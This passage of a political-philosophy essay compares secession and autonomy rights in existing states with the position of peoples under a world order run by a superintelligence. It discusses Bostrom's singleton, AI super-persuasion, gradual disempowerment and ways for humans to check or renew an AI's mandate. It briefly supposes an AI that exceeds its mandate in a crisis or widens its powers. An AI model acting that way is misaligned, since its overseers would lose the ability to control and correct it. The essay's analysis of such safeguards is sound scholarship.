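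Leventoglu and colleagues accept that autonomy, equal representation or financial transfers could also protect a region, but they see two practical advantages in a right to leave. A region that can leave doesn't need a court to change the federation's policies, and it doesn't have to foresee which of its interests will come under threat. But because leaving is expensive, the threat to leave deters only serious abuse.

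### The case against a constitutional right to leave

The American constitutional lawyer Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against a constitutional right to secede when Eastern European countries were writing new constitutions and the Soviet constitution still contained such a right. In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, Sunstein (1991) accepted that secession could be morally justified but thought that a constitution should not provide for it. He warned that a right to secede would "create dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". A region could threaten to leave over a tax or a dam, turning an ordinary dispute into one about the country's survival.

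Sunstein also thought an exit right would weaken commitment, because regions that expect to separate have less reason to compromise or invest in shared institutions. He compared this to marriage, where making divorce harder may encourage a couple to adapt to each other. To protect minorities, he preferred federalism, checks and balances, entrenched rights and courts that can strike down laws.

The bargaining example supports part of his case. If the region would have 50 on its own and the rest only 30, an equal split of the gains from staying together gives the region 60. The right to leave is worth most to a region that would do well alone, such as a province with oil, however fairly the state treats it, and may be worth very little to a poor and mistreated people.

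Wellman (2009), in *Political Coercion and Exploitation*, replies that the leverage could improve a democracy, because a majority that might lose a region has to take that region seriously. Shorten (2014), in *Constitutional Secession Rights, Exit Threats and Multinational Democracy*, thinks that cynical threats are almost impossible to carry out and that a well-designed clause could prevent the most exploitative ones. He concedes that exit rights may still give some regions unfair power.

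The philosophers Daniel Weinstock and Wayne Norman question Sunstein's comparison. Separatist movements threaten to leave whether or not the constitution lets them, so withholding a regulated right to secede often just leaves the threat unregulated. In *Constitutionalizing the right to secede*, Weinstock (2001) argued that a demanding procedure could discourage rash attempts, and that offering one could help a minority trust the majority it joins. In *Negotiating Nationalism* (2006), Norman wanted hurdles that a people with a serious grievance could clear but a politician seeking a larger budget could not.

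Britain's departure from the European Union, whose treaties let any member leave, offers some support to both sides. In February 2016 David Cameron, the British prime minister, used the prospect of a referendum to win concessions from the other members, much as Sunstein would have predicted. He then campaigned to stay and lost, so the threat was a poor bargaining tool for a leader who did not want to carry it out. In *A multilevel theory of democratic secession*, Bauböck (2019) would allow unilateral exit only to the member states of such a union, and would still require them to negotiate fair terms.

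Weinstock and Norman's argument is more persuasive where a large separatist movement already exists, as in Quebec, and Canada's duty to negotiate follows much the same thinking. Sunstein's is more persuasive for a country without such a movement, where a secession clause might give politicians the idea. A two-thirds requirement that stops a rich region from bluffing will also stop a mistreated people from leaving if 40 per cent of the territory's voters belong to the group that mistreats it.

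### Constitutions that grant exit

Governments are much more willing to keep a right to leave for themselves than to grant one to their regions. A 2010 study cited by Leventoglu and colleagues found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties. In *From Catalonia to California*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) searched the world's constitutions from 1789 to 2015 and list only ten countries that have ever let any part of their territory leave. Four of the ten have since broken up: the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro, and Sudan.

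Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1994 constitution goes further than any other secession clause still in force. It gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an "unconditional right to self-determination, including the right to secession". The people's legislature must first approve secession by a two-thirds majority. The federal government then has three years to hold a referendum, which needs only a simple majority. If it passes, the federal government hands over its powers and the two sides divide the assets.

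Ethiopia's secession clause was a concession to keep the country together. The civil war had ended in 1991 with a Tigrayan party in power. Ginsburg and Versteeg report that this party expected that the Oromo, the country's largest ethnic group, would not join the transitional government without a right to secede. Leventoglu and colleagues emphasise minorities' fear that the Amhara would dominate Ethiopia again.

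No people has left Ethiopia under article 39 of its constitution. Ginsburg and Versteeg explain that political force, rather than law, has held the country together. The secession procedure also relies on the federal government to organise a vote in which it could lose territory. In November 2020 war broke out between that government and Tigray's regional leaders, and by most estimates hundreds of thousands of people died in two years. Article 39 stayed in force throughout, but it does not seem to have given Tigray any bargaining power beyond what its army provided.

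Ethiopians have made more use of article 47, which lets a people form its own region inside the federation. The Sidama voted almost unanimously for a region in November 2019 and got it the following year. The federal government lost no territory by honouring that right, which probably helps explain why it eventually did so.

Burma's minorities also won a right to leave as a condition of joining the new state. The 1947 constitution let most of the minority states secede after ten years, though not the Kachin or the Karen. In 1962 the army seized power, partly because it saw minority demands for federalism as a step towards secession. The country's 2008 constitution provides that no part of it shall "ever secede".

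The clause in St Kitts and Nevis is more usable. Nevis, the smaller of the two Caribbean islands, has its own legislature and may leave if two-thirds of the elected members and two-thirds of the voters agree. Voters must also receive detailed proposals for the island's future constitution in advance. In August 1998, 2,427 people (61.8 per cent) voted to leave and 1,498 to stay. Secession would have succeeded if 190 people had switched their votes from staying to leaving. Nevis stayed, and both sides accepted the result. Everyone had known the threshold beforehand, whereas Canada's Clarity Act does not specify in advance what majority Quebec would need.

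A right that nobody expects to use can still matter to the people who hold it. Uzbekistan's constitution allows Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic in the west of the country, to secede by referendum, though the government is very unlikely to permit one. In late June 2022 the government proposed deleting both this right and the description of the republic as sovereign. Protests began on 1 July, at least 21 people died, and the president withdrew the changes within days.

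Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional secession clauses*, explain how a constitutional clause might affect whether a region leaves. When a region secedes, the others have to decide whether to punish it, and each wants to know what the rest will do. Their model has two stable outcomes: the region leaves and nobody punishes it, or it stays because the others would punish it for leaving. A clause can help everyone expect the same outcome. This works only if the others would be willing to let the region go once they expected each other to do so, which was never obvious in Ethiopia.

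Ginsburg and Versteeg also tested the effects of these clauses by adding their constitutional data to earlier statistical studies of secession. States whose constitutions grant a right to leave are more likely to break up, but the break-ups are less violent. Explicit bans are associated with lower popular support for secession. Support and violence are both higher where the constitution doesn't mention secession or only vaguely calls the nation indivisible, so clear rules may be safer than ambiguous ones.

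These are correlations from very few cases. Drafters often write exit clauses for states that are already likely to split, as in Sudan, where the 2005 constitution promised the south a vote after a long civil war. A clause may therefore be a result of the risk of breakup rather than its cause. The average also obscures the sharp contrast between the Soviet Union's fairly peaceful breakup and Yugoslavia's violent one.

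### Whether autonomy satisfies peoples

Most peoples have no legal provision for leaving their state, so it matters more to them whether autonomy and a share in government are enough. The best-known test is *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015) by Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug, Andreas Schädel and Julian Wucherpfennig. They compared ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War, using data on which groups had regional autonomy, shared in central government or became involved in civil wars.

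Among groups that had not fought the state before, those with autonomy were less likely to rebel. After a war, autonomy alone did not reliably prevent another, but it could help if the group also had a share in central power. Governments that wait for a rebellion before making concessions may therefore concede too little to prevent another.

Simply comparing groups with and without autonomy can make autonomy look less effective than it is, because governments often grant it to the groups they fear most. Cederman and his co-authors used colonial history to address this problem. Britain relied on regional self-government in its colonies much more than France did, so some groups inherited more autonomy for reasons unrelated to how threatening they later became. With this adjustment, autonomy appeared to prevent more conflict. But the method works only if which country colonised a place affected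 later wars through autonomy alone, and Britain and France also left behind different armies, schools and laws. The size of autonomy's effect is therefore less certain than the finding that it helps.

Bormann and colleagues, in *Power Sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace* (2019), distinguished formal power-sharing rules from how governments actually behave. They found that the rules reduced the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by leading governments to share power in practice. This fits the bargaining example, in which a guarantee has no value if the centre ignores it.

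Taking autonomy away may be worse than never granting it. David Siroky and John Cuffe, in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (2015), compared more than 300 groups between 1960 and 2000 and found separatism most likely among those that had lost autonomy. They argue that a group with autonomy can organise but has less reason to leave, while a group that never had it may have a grievance but lacks leaders and institutions. A group that has lost autonomy has the grievance and often still has the networks to organise, as Kosovo's Albanians did after 1990. However, separatism may partly cause the loss of autonomy, because governments sometimes abolish a region's autonomy when separatism there is already growing.

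In *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (2021), Micha Germann and Nicholas Sambanis found that lost autonomy helped to predict which groups would make peaceful separatist claims, while exclusion from central government was more closely associated with those claims turning violent. A people may therefore need both autonomy and a share in central power. In *Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence* (2025), Andreas Juon found that autonomy can reduce fighting against the state while increasing violence between groups inside the autonomous region.

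Most of this research measures rebellion or separatist claims, but these are poor measures of satisfaction. A people may be quiet because it is content, as most Ålanders seem to be, or because protest is too dangerous. Lithuania had almost no armed resistance to Soviet rule from the mid-1950s. In February 1991, after Soviet control had weakened, more than 90 per cent of those who voted there supported independence. A data set that ended in 1985 would have classed Lithuania as peaceful. The peoples that autonomy satisfied least also drop out of such data if they manage to leave.

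The studies have a deeper limit as evidence of how autonomy would work if exit were impossible. Secession was illegal or extremely dangerous for most of the groups they cover, but rarely unthinkable. A people could rebel, find a foreign ally or wait for the state to weaken, and its unhappiest members could often emigrate. Governments granted autonomy partly because of these possibilities, which also gave them reason to keep their promises.

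No group in the data lived under an authority with no rivals, no outside territory and no prospect of collapse. The statistics therefore cannot show whether such an authority would grant autonomy and respect it once granted, or whether a people would accept the same schools, budget and parliament as readily if it knew that no later generation could choose to leave. Under such an authority, the guarantee in the bargaining example would need an enforcer that the centre could not overrule, and the people could not fall back on leaving if that enforcer failed.

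## Whether the model carries over to a global order run by a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task, alone governs the whole world. Its makers intended it to serve humanity, and it does. Each people runs its own schools, courts and land and has a voice in decisions that affect everyone, but no people may leave. This is roughly what international law offers a people inside a state, except that a global order has nothing outside it.

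Philosophers sometimes call a world with one highest decision-making authority a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) introduced the term and defines this authority as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A single global order could still be very diverse. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence that enforced a few background conditions and otherwise stayed almost unnoticed.

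Bostrom thinks a single global order will more likely than not form eventually. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes one way it could happen. The first project to build AI with general human abilities might use it to reach superintelligence so quickly that no rival could catch up, and the project would then be a world government in practice. MacAskill and Hadshar do not predict this, but they take it seriously because nobody can rule out such rapid progress.

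### Individuals, countries and humankind

The best-known proposal for what a well-meaning superintelligence should do is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would model living people, work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those idealised wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary that Yudkowsky helped to edit, keeps the same idea and refers to what "most existing humans" would want.

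In the 2004 version, strength of feeling counts as well as numbers. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent, and it takes less agreement to block something than to do it. These rules would give a small people something close to a veto if its members felt strongly and alike. But Yudkowsky demoted the rules to optional features in the same essay, because he worried that they would make the system too hard to improve.

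Yudkowsky also accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, replied that a minority should have power at least over its own members. Yudkowsky answered that this would settle a moral question in advance for everyone. He argued that people could later move from collective decisions to individual ones but not back, so the starting point had to be collective. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights, but he refused to write one in himself because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

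Rovner was defending individuals, but a people that asks for autonomy makes the same kind of claim, to power only over itself. Under Yudkowsky's answer, humankind might grant a people that power, but no people starts with it. He hardly discusses peoples in his essay, though he does remark that the initial design would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. Drafters made a similar choice in the 1970 Declaration when they replaced "all distinct peoples" with "the whole people".

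The Effective Altruism Forum essay *time to think about asi constitutions* objects that the scheme assumes the opinions of multitudes can be reduced to a single "we". Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* describes a variant that comes closer to recognising peoples, because it is meant to reflect the moral preferences of different cultural groups.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask which features of policy would matter more than usual if superintelligence were coming, without proposing a particular government. One is a guaranteed minimum for values that few people hold and few oppose, including "community goods", because a vastly richer world could satisfy them with a tiny fraction of its resources. Another is a wide distribution of power, so that individuals keep control of their own lives. Under such policies, a people could get its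 language schools and festivals without anyone deciding its political status.

The Forethought note comes closest to the concerns of international law. It proposes that a coalition of democracies govern the first AGI project and give other countries major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Those assurances would protect existing states, so peoples within them, such as the Crees or the Southern Cameroonians, would have to rely on the governments they already have.

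In all these proposals, the parties are individuals, existing countries or humankind as a whole. The comparison of the single global order to a state that contains several peoples does not appear in any of them, and it goes further than their arguments.

### Communities, peoples and the whole order

A person can leave one community for another. A people can change its place inside the order, for example by separating from a larger region, uniting with a neighbour or renegotiating its powers. It can also leave the order altogether, so that it answers to no higher authority. Below, *departure* refers only to this last case.

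Political philosophers have thought most about the individual who wants to leave a community. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everyone. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people start and join communities of any kind. A community may impose strict rules that a state could not justly impose on everybody, because its members can leave. A central authority stops communities from attacking each other, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave.

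In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas pictures society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He starts from freedom of association, which includes the freedom to leave, and argues that outsiders should not interfere with a community, even a harsh one, if its members are free to leave. He is much more suspicious of central power than Nozick, and describes an order in which no single authority controls the laws. A superintelligence with the final say would conflict with his theory even if it never used its power.

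The blogger Scott Alexander combined parts of both pictures in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). In his thought experiment, anyone who dislikes existing societies can start a new one on an empty island. A central government called UniGov prevents wars between islands and deals with harms that cross between them, such as pollution. It also makes sure that everyone, including children, knows that other islands exist and can move to them.

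| | A person leaves a community | A people changes its place inside the order | A people leaves the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | The central authority guarantees it | Communities may form, merge and divide by agreement | He makes no provision for it |
| Kukathas | A basic freedom, even when leaving is costly | Follows from free association | His principle favours it, and he wants no supreme authority in the first place |
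| Alexander | UniGov guarantees it | Any group can settle a new island | He makes no provision for it |

Nozick and Alexander have a good reason for not giving communities a right to leave the framework. That right can conflict with the freedom of individual members, because someone has to enforce each person's right to leave a community that wants to keep them. A community that could leave the framework could escape that enforcement and stop its members from leaving.

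Leaving a community can also be very expensive. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba after changing their religion could claim no share of its property. Kukathas accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that a girl with little schooling and an early marriage has no realistic chance to go. Kukathas had written in 1992 that a real freedom to leave depends on a wider society that will take people in. A single global order could provide that for individuals better than any state has, but a people that wanted to leave the order itself would have no wider society to join.

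Moving within the order is easy in Alexander's story because the islands are empty. On Earth, two peoples may want the same city, and wealth cannot produce a second one with the same history. Even so, an order could be generous in most cases, as Ethiopia was when it gave the Sidama their own region. If the central authority kept only the power to inspect for weapons and to protect people who want to move, a people might control more of its own affairs than many small states do now. But it would have no assurance that the authority would not take more power later.

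### The case for refusing departure

A state can survive the loss of a province, but a single global order stops being single if a people secedes, unless that people moves very far away. Bostrom points out that an Earth government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within its reach. Several singletons could exist only if they were too far apart to affect one another. Letting one people secede would therefore bring back the problems that a single authority is supposed to solve, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space.

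The danger of weapons is the most serious of these problems. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence could help someone invent a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once designed, and that preventing this might take extreme forms of global surveillance and restraint. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a few household materials. Among billions of people, some would have used it. He argued that if such a technology arrives, civilisation will probably survive only with very effective policing and global governance, though he did not claim to know that one is coming. The same argument applies to a people that leaves and builds a hostile superintelligence of its own.

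This argument strongly supports inspecting laboratories and data centres everywhere, but it does not support controlling anyone's schools or courts. It rules out complete independence while such weapons are possible, even for a people that agrees to accept inspections after leaving. Inspections protect people only if the central authority can force its inspectors in, and a people subject to that power has not fully left. The argument also supports giving each people every power that is compatible with inspection.

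A people's departure could be just as dangerous for its own members. Rulers who feared no higher authority could imprison dissidents or stop them from leaving. They could also create and mistreat digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such minds might suffer deep inside a computer, with no face or voice to alert anyone. The order would still be a powerful neighbour and might intervene, but if it did so whenever it saw fit, the people's independence would mean little.

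Shared resources are the weakest reason to refuse to let a people leave. A departing people might claim more than its share of the oceans or the sun's energy, or start with a small share and grow quickly by taking what nobody yet owns. These risks justify insisting on terms, as Canada could with Quebec over debt and borders, but not refusal. A superintelligence should be better than human negotiators at finding a fair division.

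If the authority refuses, it probably owes the people compensation. Nozick argued that a community may forbid actions that risk harming others, but must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. He was writing about individuals who wanted to enforce their own rights, but a people that would have left peacefully and built nothing dangerous has a similar complaint, since it gives up its independence for everyone else's safety.

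### The case against refusing it

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states, even at the risk of war, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as the territory they govern grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy what was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states instead.

Part of this argument depends on distance, which weakened a ruler's control when orders travelled by horse. A superintelligence could watch a remote island as closely as a capital city, so its rule probably wouldn't collapse as Kant expected. That makes the danger he feared worse, because the despotism he described eventually ended. Bostrom thinks that a single global order might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

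Even a superintelligence that serves humanity, rather than ruling as a despot, can be wrong. Bostrom lists several protections against a ruinous system when only one state among many adopts it: competitors may overtake the state, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, discoveries made elsewhere may reach it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. He concludes that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton.

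He adds that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. That variety would help with mistakes made by individual communities. If one people's schools taught children much better than another's, everyone could see it. It would help much less with a mistake the central authority made everywhere. If the authority wrongly decided that a certain kind of digital mind could not suffer, and applied that view throughout the world, no society would be treating such minds differently and so reveal the error.

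*Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It defends markets and democracy for a far future with transformative AI and space colonies, and argues that democratic institutions could go on correcting mistakes and accommodating reasonable disagreement. Voters have often corrected their governments without help from a foreign rival, because they could remove the people in charge. But under a superintelligence with final authority, they could remove a mayor or a regional parliament but not the most important decision-maker.

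Rough arithmetic suggests that whether departure would make the world safer depends on how far the harm from one authority's failure spreads. Suppose that any supreme authority has a 10 per cent chance of going badly wrong. Under a single authority, that is also the chance that all of humanity suffers. If humanity is instead divided equally among ten independent authorities whose failures are unrelated, a tenth of humanity still suffers on average, but the chance that everyone does falls to one in ten billion. If a failure anywhere destroys everyone, however, the chance of disaster rises from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent, because avoiding it requires all ten authorities to succeed.

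Whether a people should be free to leave therefore depends on whether a disaster would spread beyond the place where it started. The harm from a doomsday weapon would spread, while the harm from bad schools, religious persecution and economic stagnation would mostly stay local. The example also assumes that the ten authorities fail independently, which would be false if they all relied on copies of the same AI.

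The remaining objection is that peoples have not consented. Some argue that people consent to a government by staying under it. David Hume replied with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Most people under existing states are in a similar position, but at least some of them can move to another state.

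Asking every people to vote on joining would be better than assuming its consent, but the vote might not mean much. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any deal. They conclude that consent could then no longer be nearly enough to make an arrangement acceptable. The superintelligence proposing the order would presumably have this ability, whether or not it meant to use it. A vote held after the order exists has a different weakness, because a vote to stay shows acceptance only if leaving is a real possibility, as it was when Alberta voted to stay in Canada.

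No vote could bind later generations for ever either. The rules that bind Quebec's later majorities at least include a way to negotiate secession. The Forethought note suggests that any governing arrangement for the first AGI project should expire after a set number of years, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it, like the one made by the countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes more generally that humanity aim for a waystation he calls "viatopia" instead of a fixed ideal society. This approach is sensible, and a temporary ban on departure would be much easier to accept than a permanent one. But the peoples would need some way to make the authority renegotiate when the time came.

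### What a people inside a state can fall back on

Åland got its guarantees largely because Sweden took up its cause. NATO intervened for Kosovo's Albanians, and India for the Bengalis of East Pakistan. Each of these outsiders, whatever its motives, gave a weaker people bargaining power. Under a single global order, other peoples might sympathise, but they would all be subject to the same authority the complaint was against.

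Foreign recognition would also disappear, because a people that declared itself independent of the whole order would have nobody to recognise it except the authority it had rejected. Canada's judges had counted on foreign recognition as the only outside check on negotiations with Quebec.

People could still move between communities, perhaps more freely than now, and communities that treated their members badly would shrink. Emigration worried Ireland's politicians because the country lost the people who left. A superintelligence that governed every community would lose nobody when people moved, so their leaving would put pressure only on the community they left.

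States also have weaknesses that help the peoples inside them. They run out of money, lose wars and fail to notice things. Lithuania got its chance to regain independence when the Soviet Union weakened. Many peoples have kept a language or a religion alive in private in the hope of better times. If a global order run by a superintelligence is as stable as Bostrom thinks possible, waiting for it to weaken would achieve nothing.

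A people that cannot leave might be better off in one respect under a superintelligence than under a state. Governments hold on to regions partly for their taxes, oil and soldiers. A superintelligence that wanted nothing for itself would have no reason to exploit such a people, as the centre did in the earlier bargaining example. With the growth that Bostrom and colleagues consider possible, it could also be generous while taking almost nothing from anyone else.

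But an authority that needs nothing from a people loses nothing when that people refuses to cooperate. A strike or a tax boycott puts pressure on a state because the state depends on work and revenue, but it would put none on a superintelligence whose machines did the work. The people would depend entirely on the authority's goodwill, or on whatever rules its makers had built in. Other peoples might still want this people's land, and could try to get it by persuading or outvoting the authority's advisers.

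A people's voice would be harder to measure too. Parliaments usually share out seats by population, but a digital mind can copy itself. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if digital minds had equal votes, a group could multiply until it outvoted everyone else. A people with 15 per cent of the votes could reach 55 per cent in a week. The Forethought note proposes fixed, weighted votes for countries for this reason, but acknowledges that the weights could become very unfair as populations change. If peoples had fixed votes, somebody would also have to draw up a closed list of them, because otherwise any group could gain votes by splitting in two, and a people left off the list would have nowhere else to apply.

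### Territorial integrity when there is only one government

Governments defend territorial integrity mainly as a way to keep peace between states. If a neighbour is forbidden to break up a country, it has less reason to arm that country's rebels. With only one government in the world, no other state could seize a province or sponsor a revolt, so this reason for refusing to let a people leave would disappear.

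The fear of catastrophic weapons could replace territorial integrity as the reason for forbidding secession, but it would justify a ban in fewer cases. Territorial integrity protects a state even against the loss of a region that threatens nobody, but the fear of weapons justifies a ban only while a departing people could build something that endangers the rest. If reliable defences against such weapons became available, the authority would need another reason to refuse.

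The end of rivalry between states would also make it easier to change borders inside the order. Fear of Bolshevism helped keep Åland in Finland, but the authority would have no rival to guard against. A people divided between several regions could unite, and one that always lost votes in its region could form a region of its own, without weakening anybody's defences. A superintelligence that refused such changes could not cite defence as a reason, as governments do today.

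Protecting minorities is a better reason to deny a right to leave, and it would apply almost as strongly under a superintelligence. Nearly every territory that might leave contains people who would rather stay. Where they live too close to the others to vote separately, the authority could offer them good homes elsewhere. That would be far kinder than the displacement in Cyprus in 1974, but the authority would still be asking people to give up their homes so that their neighbours could be independent.

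A superintelligence that relied on the safeguard clause would also have to meet the clause's condition of representing the whole people. Crawford likewise assumed, in arguing for treating colonies differently, that other peoples already share in government on equal terms. Under a superintelligence with final authority, the peoples might be equal to one another, but none would share in the final decisions.

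The order looks more like a colony than a state in that its ruler would be distinct from every people it governed. Cassese traced the colonies' right to independence partly to that kind of difference. The superintelligence's greater competence would not justify its rule under the law of decolonisation. The UN General Assembly declared in 1960 that a people's lack of political or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

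Yudkowsky would reject the comparison, because he designed his scheme so that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". If the AI's decisions really follow from what people want, it is closer to a civil service than to a colonial power. The system would also replace itself or shut down if humankind's idealised wishes were against the whole arrangement. But only humankind as a whole could end it this way, and no single people could leave on its own. The UN treated most colonies in much the same way, as when the General Assembly opposed letting Mayotte choose separately from the rest of the Comoros.

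## What could stand in for exit under a superintelligence

If no people may leave the whole order, other rules must give its ruler a reason to listen. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a superintelligence with authority over only a few listed matters, such as checking that states keep their treaties, while local and national institutions keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must reauthorise it at intervals. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and still finds four lasting weaknesses. People could not follow its reasons, effectively contest its decisions or stop its mandate from growing, and they would have no backup if it failed.

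His order contains no special rules for peoples. An invented case helps to show which rules might protect them.

### An invented people that votes to leave

Imagine a people called the Delvans, who number 15 million in a world of 8 billion and live in one river delta. A superintelligence has the final say over the whole world and enforces the laws of a world assembly with 1,000 members. The Delvans elect two members, slightly more than their share.

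Delvan families teach their children at home, without AI, until age twelve, and most Delvans see this as the centre of their way of life. The assembly votes by 870 to 130 to give every child in the world an AI tutor from age four. Its reasons are respectable, since tutored children learn faster and can report abuse. After two years of fruitless objections, the Delvans hold a referendum on leaving the order. The question is clear, and they have set a two-thirds threshold in advance. On a turnout of 88 per cent, 81 per cent vote to leave.

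Without further safeguards, the tutors arrive anyway. Seven rules might change that.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of authority | A people loses fair representation | Ends the order's authority over that people |
| Independent judge | A people complains that the order broke a rule | Decides the complaint and orders a remedy |
| Guaranteed resources and powers | Nothing; they always apply | Give the people property and subjects on which it alone legislates |
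| Veto | A proposal especially affects one people | Lets that people block it |
| Duty to negotiate | A people votes clearly to leave | Obliges the order to discuss departure in good faith |
| Periodic renewal | A fixed date | Ends the ruler's mandate unless voters renew it |
| Free movement | A person decides to go | Lets that person join another community |

### Representation, judges and guarantees

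The 1970 safeguard clause protects states with representative governments but does not specify what a state loses if its government is unrepresentative. The makers of a superintelligence could settle this in advance by making its authority over a people end if that people loses fair representation. This would help a people whose representatives the assembly had expelled, but not the Delvans, who have their two seats and are still outvoted.

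A ruler could also satisfy this rule in form only. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing law. The Delvans' members could then vote freely in an assembly that decided very little. A stricter trigger would depend on results, such as whether a people had lost every vote for ten years on subjects it had named beforehand. But a people that wanted to leave could name subjects on which nobody would agree with it. And since a complete lapse would also end weapons inspections, a judge would hesitate to declare one.

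Somebody other than the ruler has to make such decisions, and Rost's comparison with central banks shows why a human court might not be enough. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a superintelligence, they would all weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work for themselves. A court that relied on the superintelligence for its facts would have the same problem.

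A second superintelligence, built by different people, could advise the court. Rost thinks that several systems checking one another might reduce the danger of relying on one, though he analyses only a single system. But two systems trained on similar material could share blind spots. Giving the court narrow questions would also help. Human judges could establish whether the order had sent tutors into the delta against a rule, but probably not whether AI tutoring is best for children in the long run.

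A judge alone makes no difference to the Delvans, because the assembly passed the tutor law properly and an honest judge would uphold it. A judge becomes valuable when there is a guarantee to enforce, just as the floor in the earlier bargaining example had value only if the centre could not ignore it.

Guaranteed powers could change the outcome. If the order's founding rules reserve schooling to each people, the tutor law does not apply in the delta, and the Delvans probably never hold their referendum. Guaranteed resources would help them pay for their schools at very little cost to anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to about $6 quadrillion a year, 5 per cent of it would give every person $40,000. That economy would be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, depending on the measure. Payments to the Delvans would take about one ten-thousandth of its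 output.

The payments could still weaken the Delvans. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and warn that the same could happen where governments hand out wealth produced by AI. An authority that could stop the Delvans' payments would have power over them even if it never threatened to do so. Land, power stations and computers that the Delvans owned would be safer than an allowance, as long as the judge could protect their ownership.

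Guaranteed powers can also shrink without anybody breaking a rule. Rost expects legislatures to hand over one subject after another because the superintelligence does each job better. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Boundaries between subjects are vague, so the assembly could defend the tutor law as child protection rather than schooling. The Delvans could slow this drift with a rule that any power they hand over returns after ten years unless they vote to renew the transfer. But drafters cannot foresee everything, and few would have thought to reserve a right to raise children without AI before somebody proposed requiring it.

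### Vetoes, negotiation and renewal

A strong enough veto could cover what the drafters missed. The European Union has a weaker version. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission has to review it. Rost recounts how twelve parliaments did this in 2012 over a proposal on workers' right to take collective action. The Commission could legally have gone ahead, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that member governments did not support it. The Delvans, with two seats in 1,000, could not even force a review under such a rule.

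If every people could block any world law, however, the assembly would pass almost nothing. An opt-out would do less damage, because a people would exempt only its own territory. The Delvans would keep their schools while everyone else got tutors. Peoples could not be allowed to opt out of laws on weapons. The judge would also have to decide whether a law mainly affected the people that wanted to opt out. The tutor law is a hard case because it affects Delvan children most, and some of them might want a tutor.

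The referendum would clearly trigger a duty to negotiate like Canada's, so the order could not answer only with a larger school budget. But with no foreign governments to disapprove of bad faith, it could stall. To deal with this, its founding rules could define a form of self-rule that the people would get automatically if the talks produced no agreement within three years. The Delvans could then refuse a bad offer, knowing what they would have without a deal.

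They would still be bargaining with something that could out-argue all of them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent to a deal might count only if the human side had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI "guardian" assigned to protect that side approved the deal. This is sensible, but somebody would have to build the adviser without the ruler's help. The Delvans would also have to trust an AI with their future, though they keep AI away from their children.

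Periodic renewal has a precedent in the Roman dictators, who could hold emergency powers for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the limit worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him. He lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. None of these conditions would reliably hold for a superintelligence.

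If all of humankind voted together on renewal, the Delvans would cast fewer than one vote in 500. If each people voted for itself, the Delvans could decline, but this would amount to a right to leave on fixed dates, and the danger of weapons is an argument against that too. A compromise would let each people decline everything except the control of such dangers. Even then, the vote could become a formality, because few people would dare to vote against a superintelligence that had run their hospitals, power grid and food supply for thirty years. For refusal to be a real option, a people would have to keep the skills and equipment to manage without the superintelligence, and practise using them.

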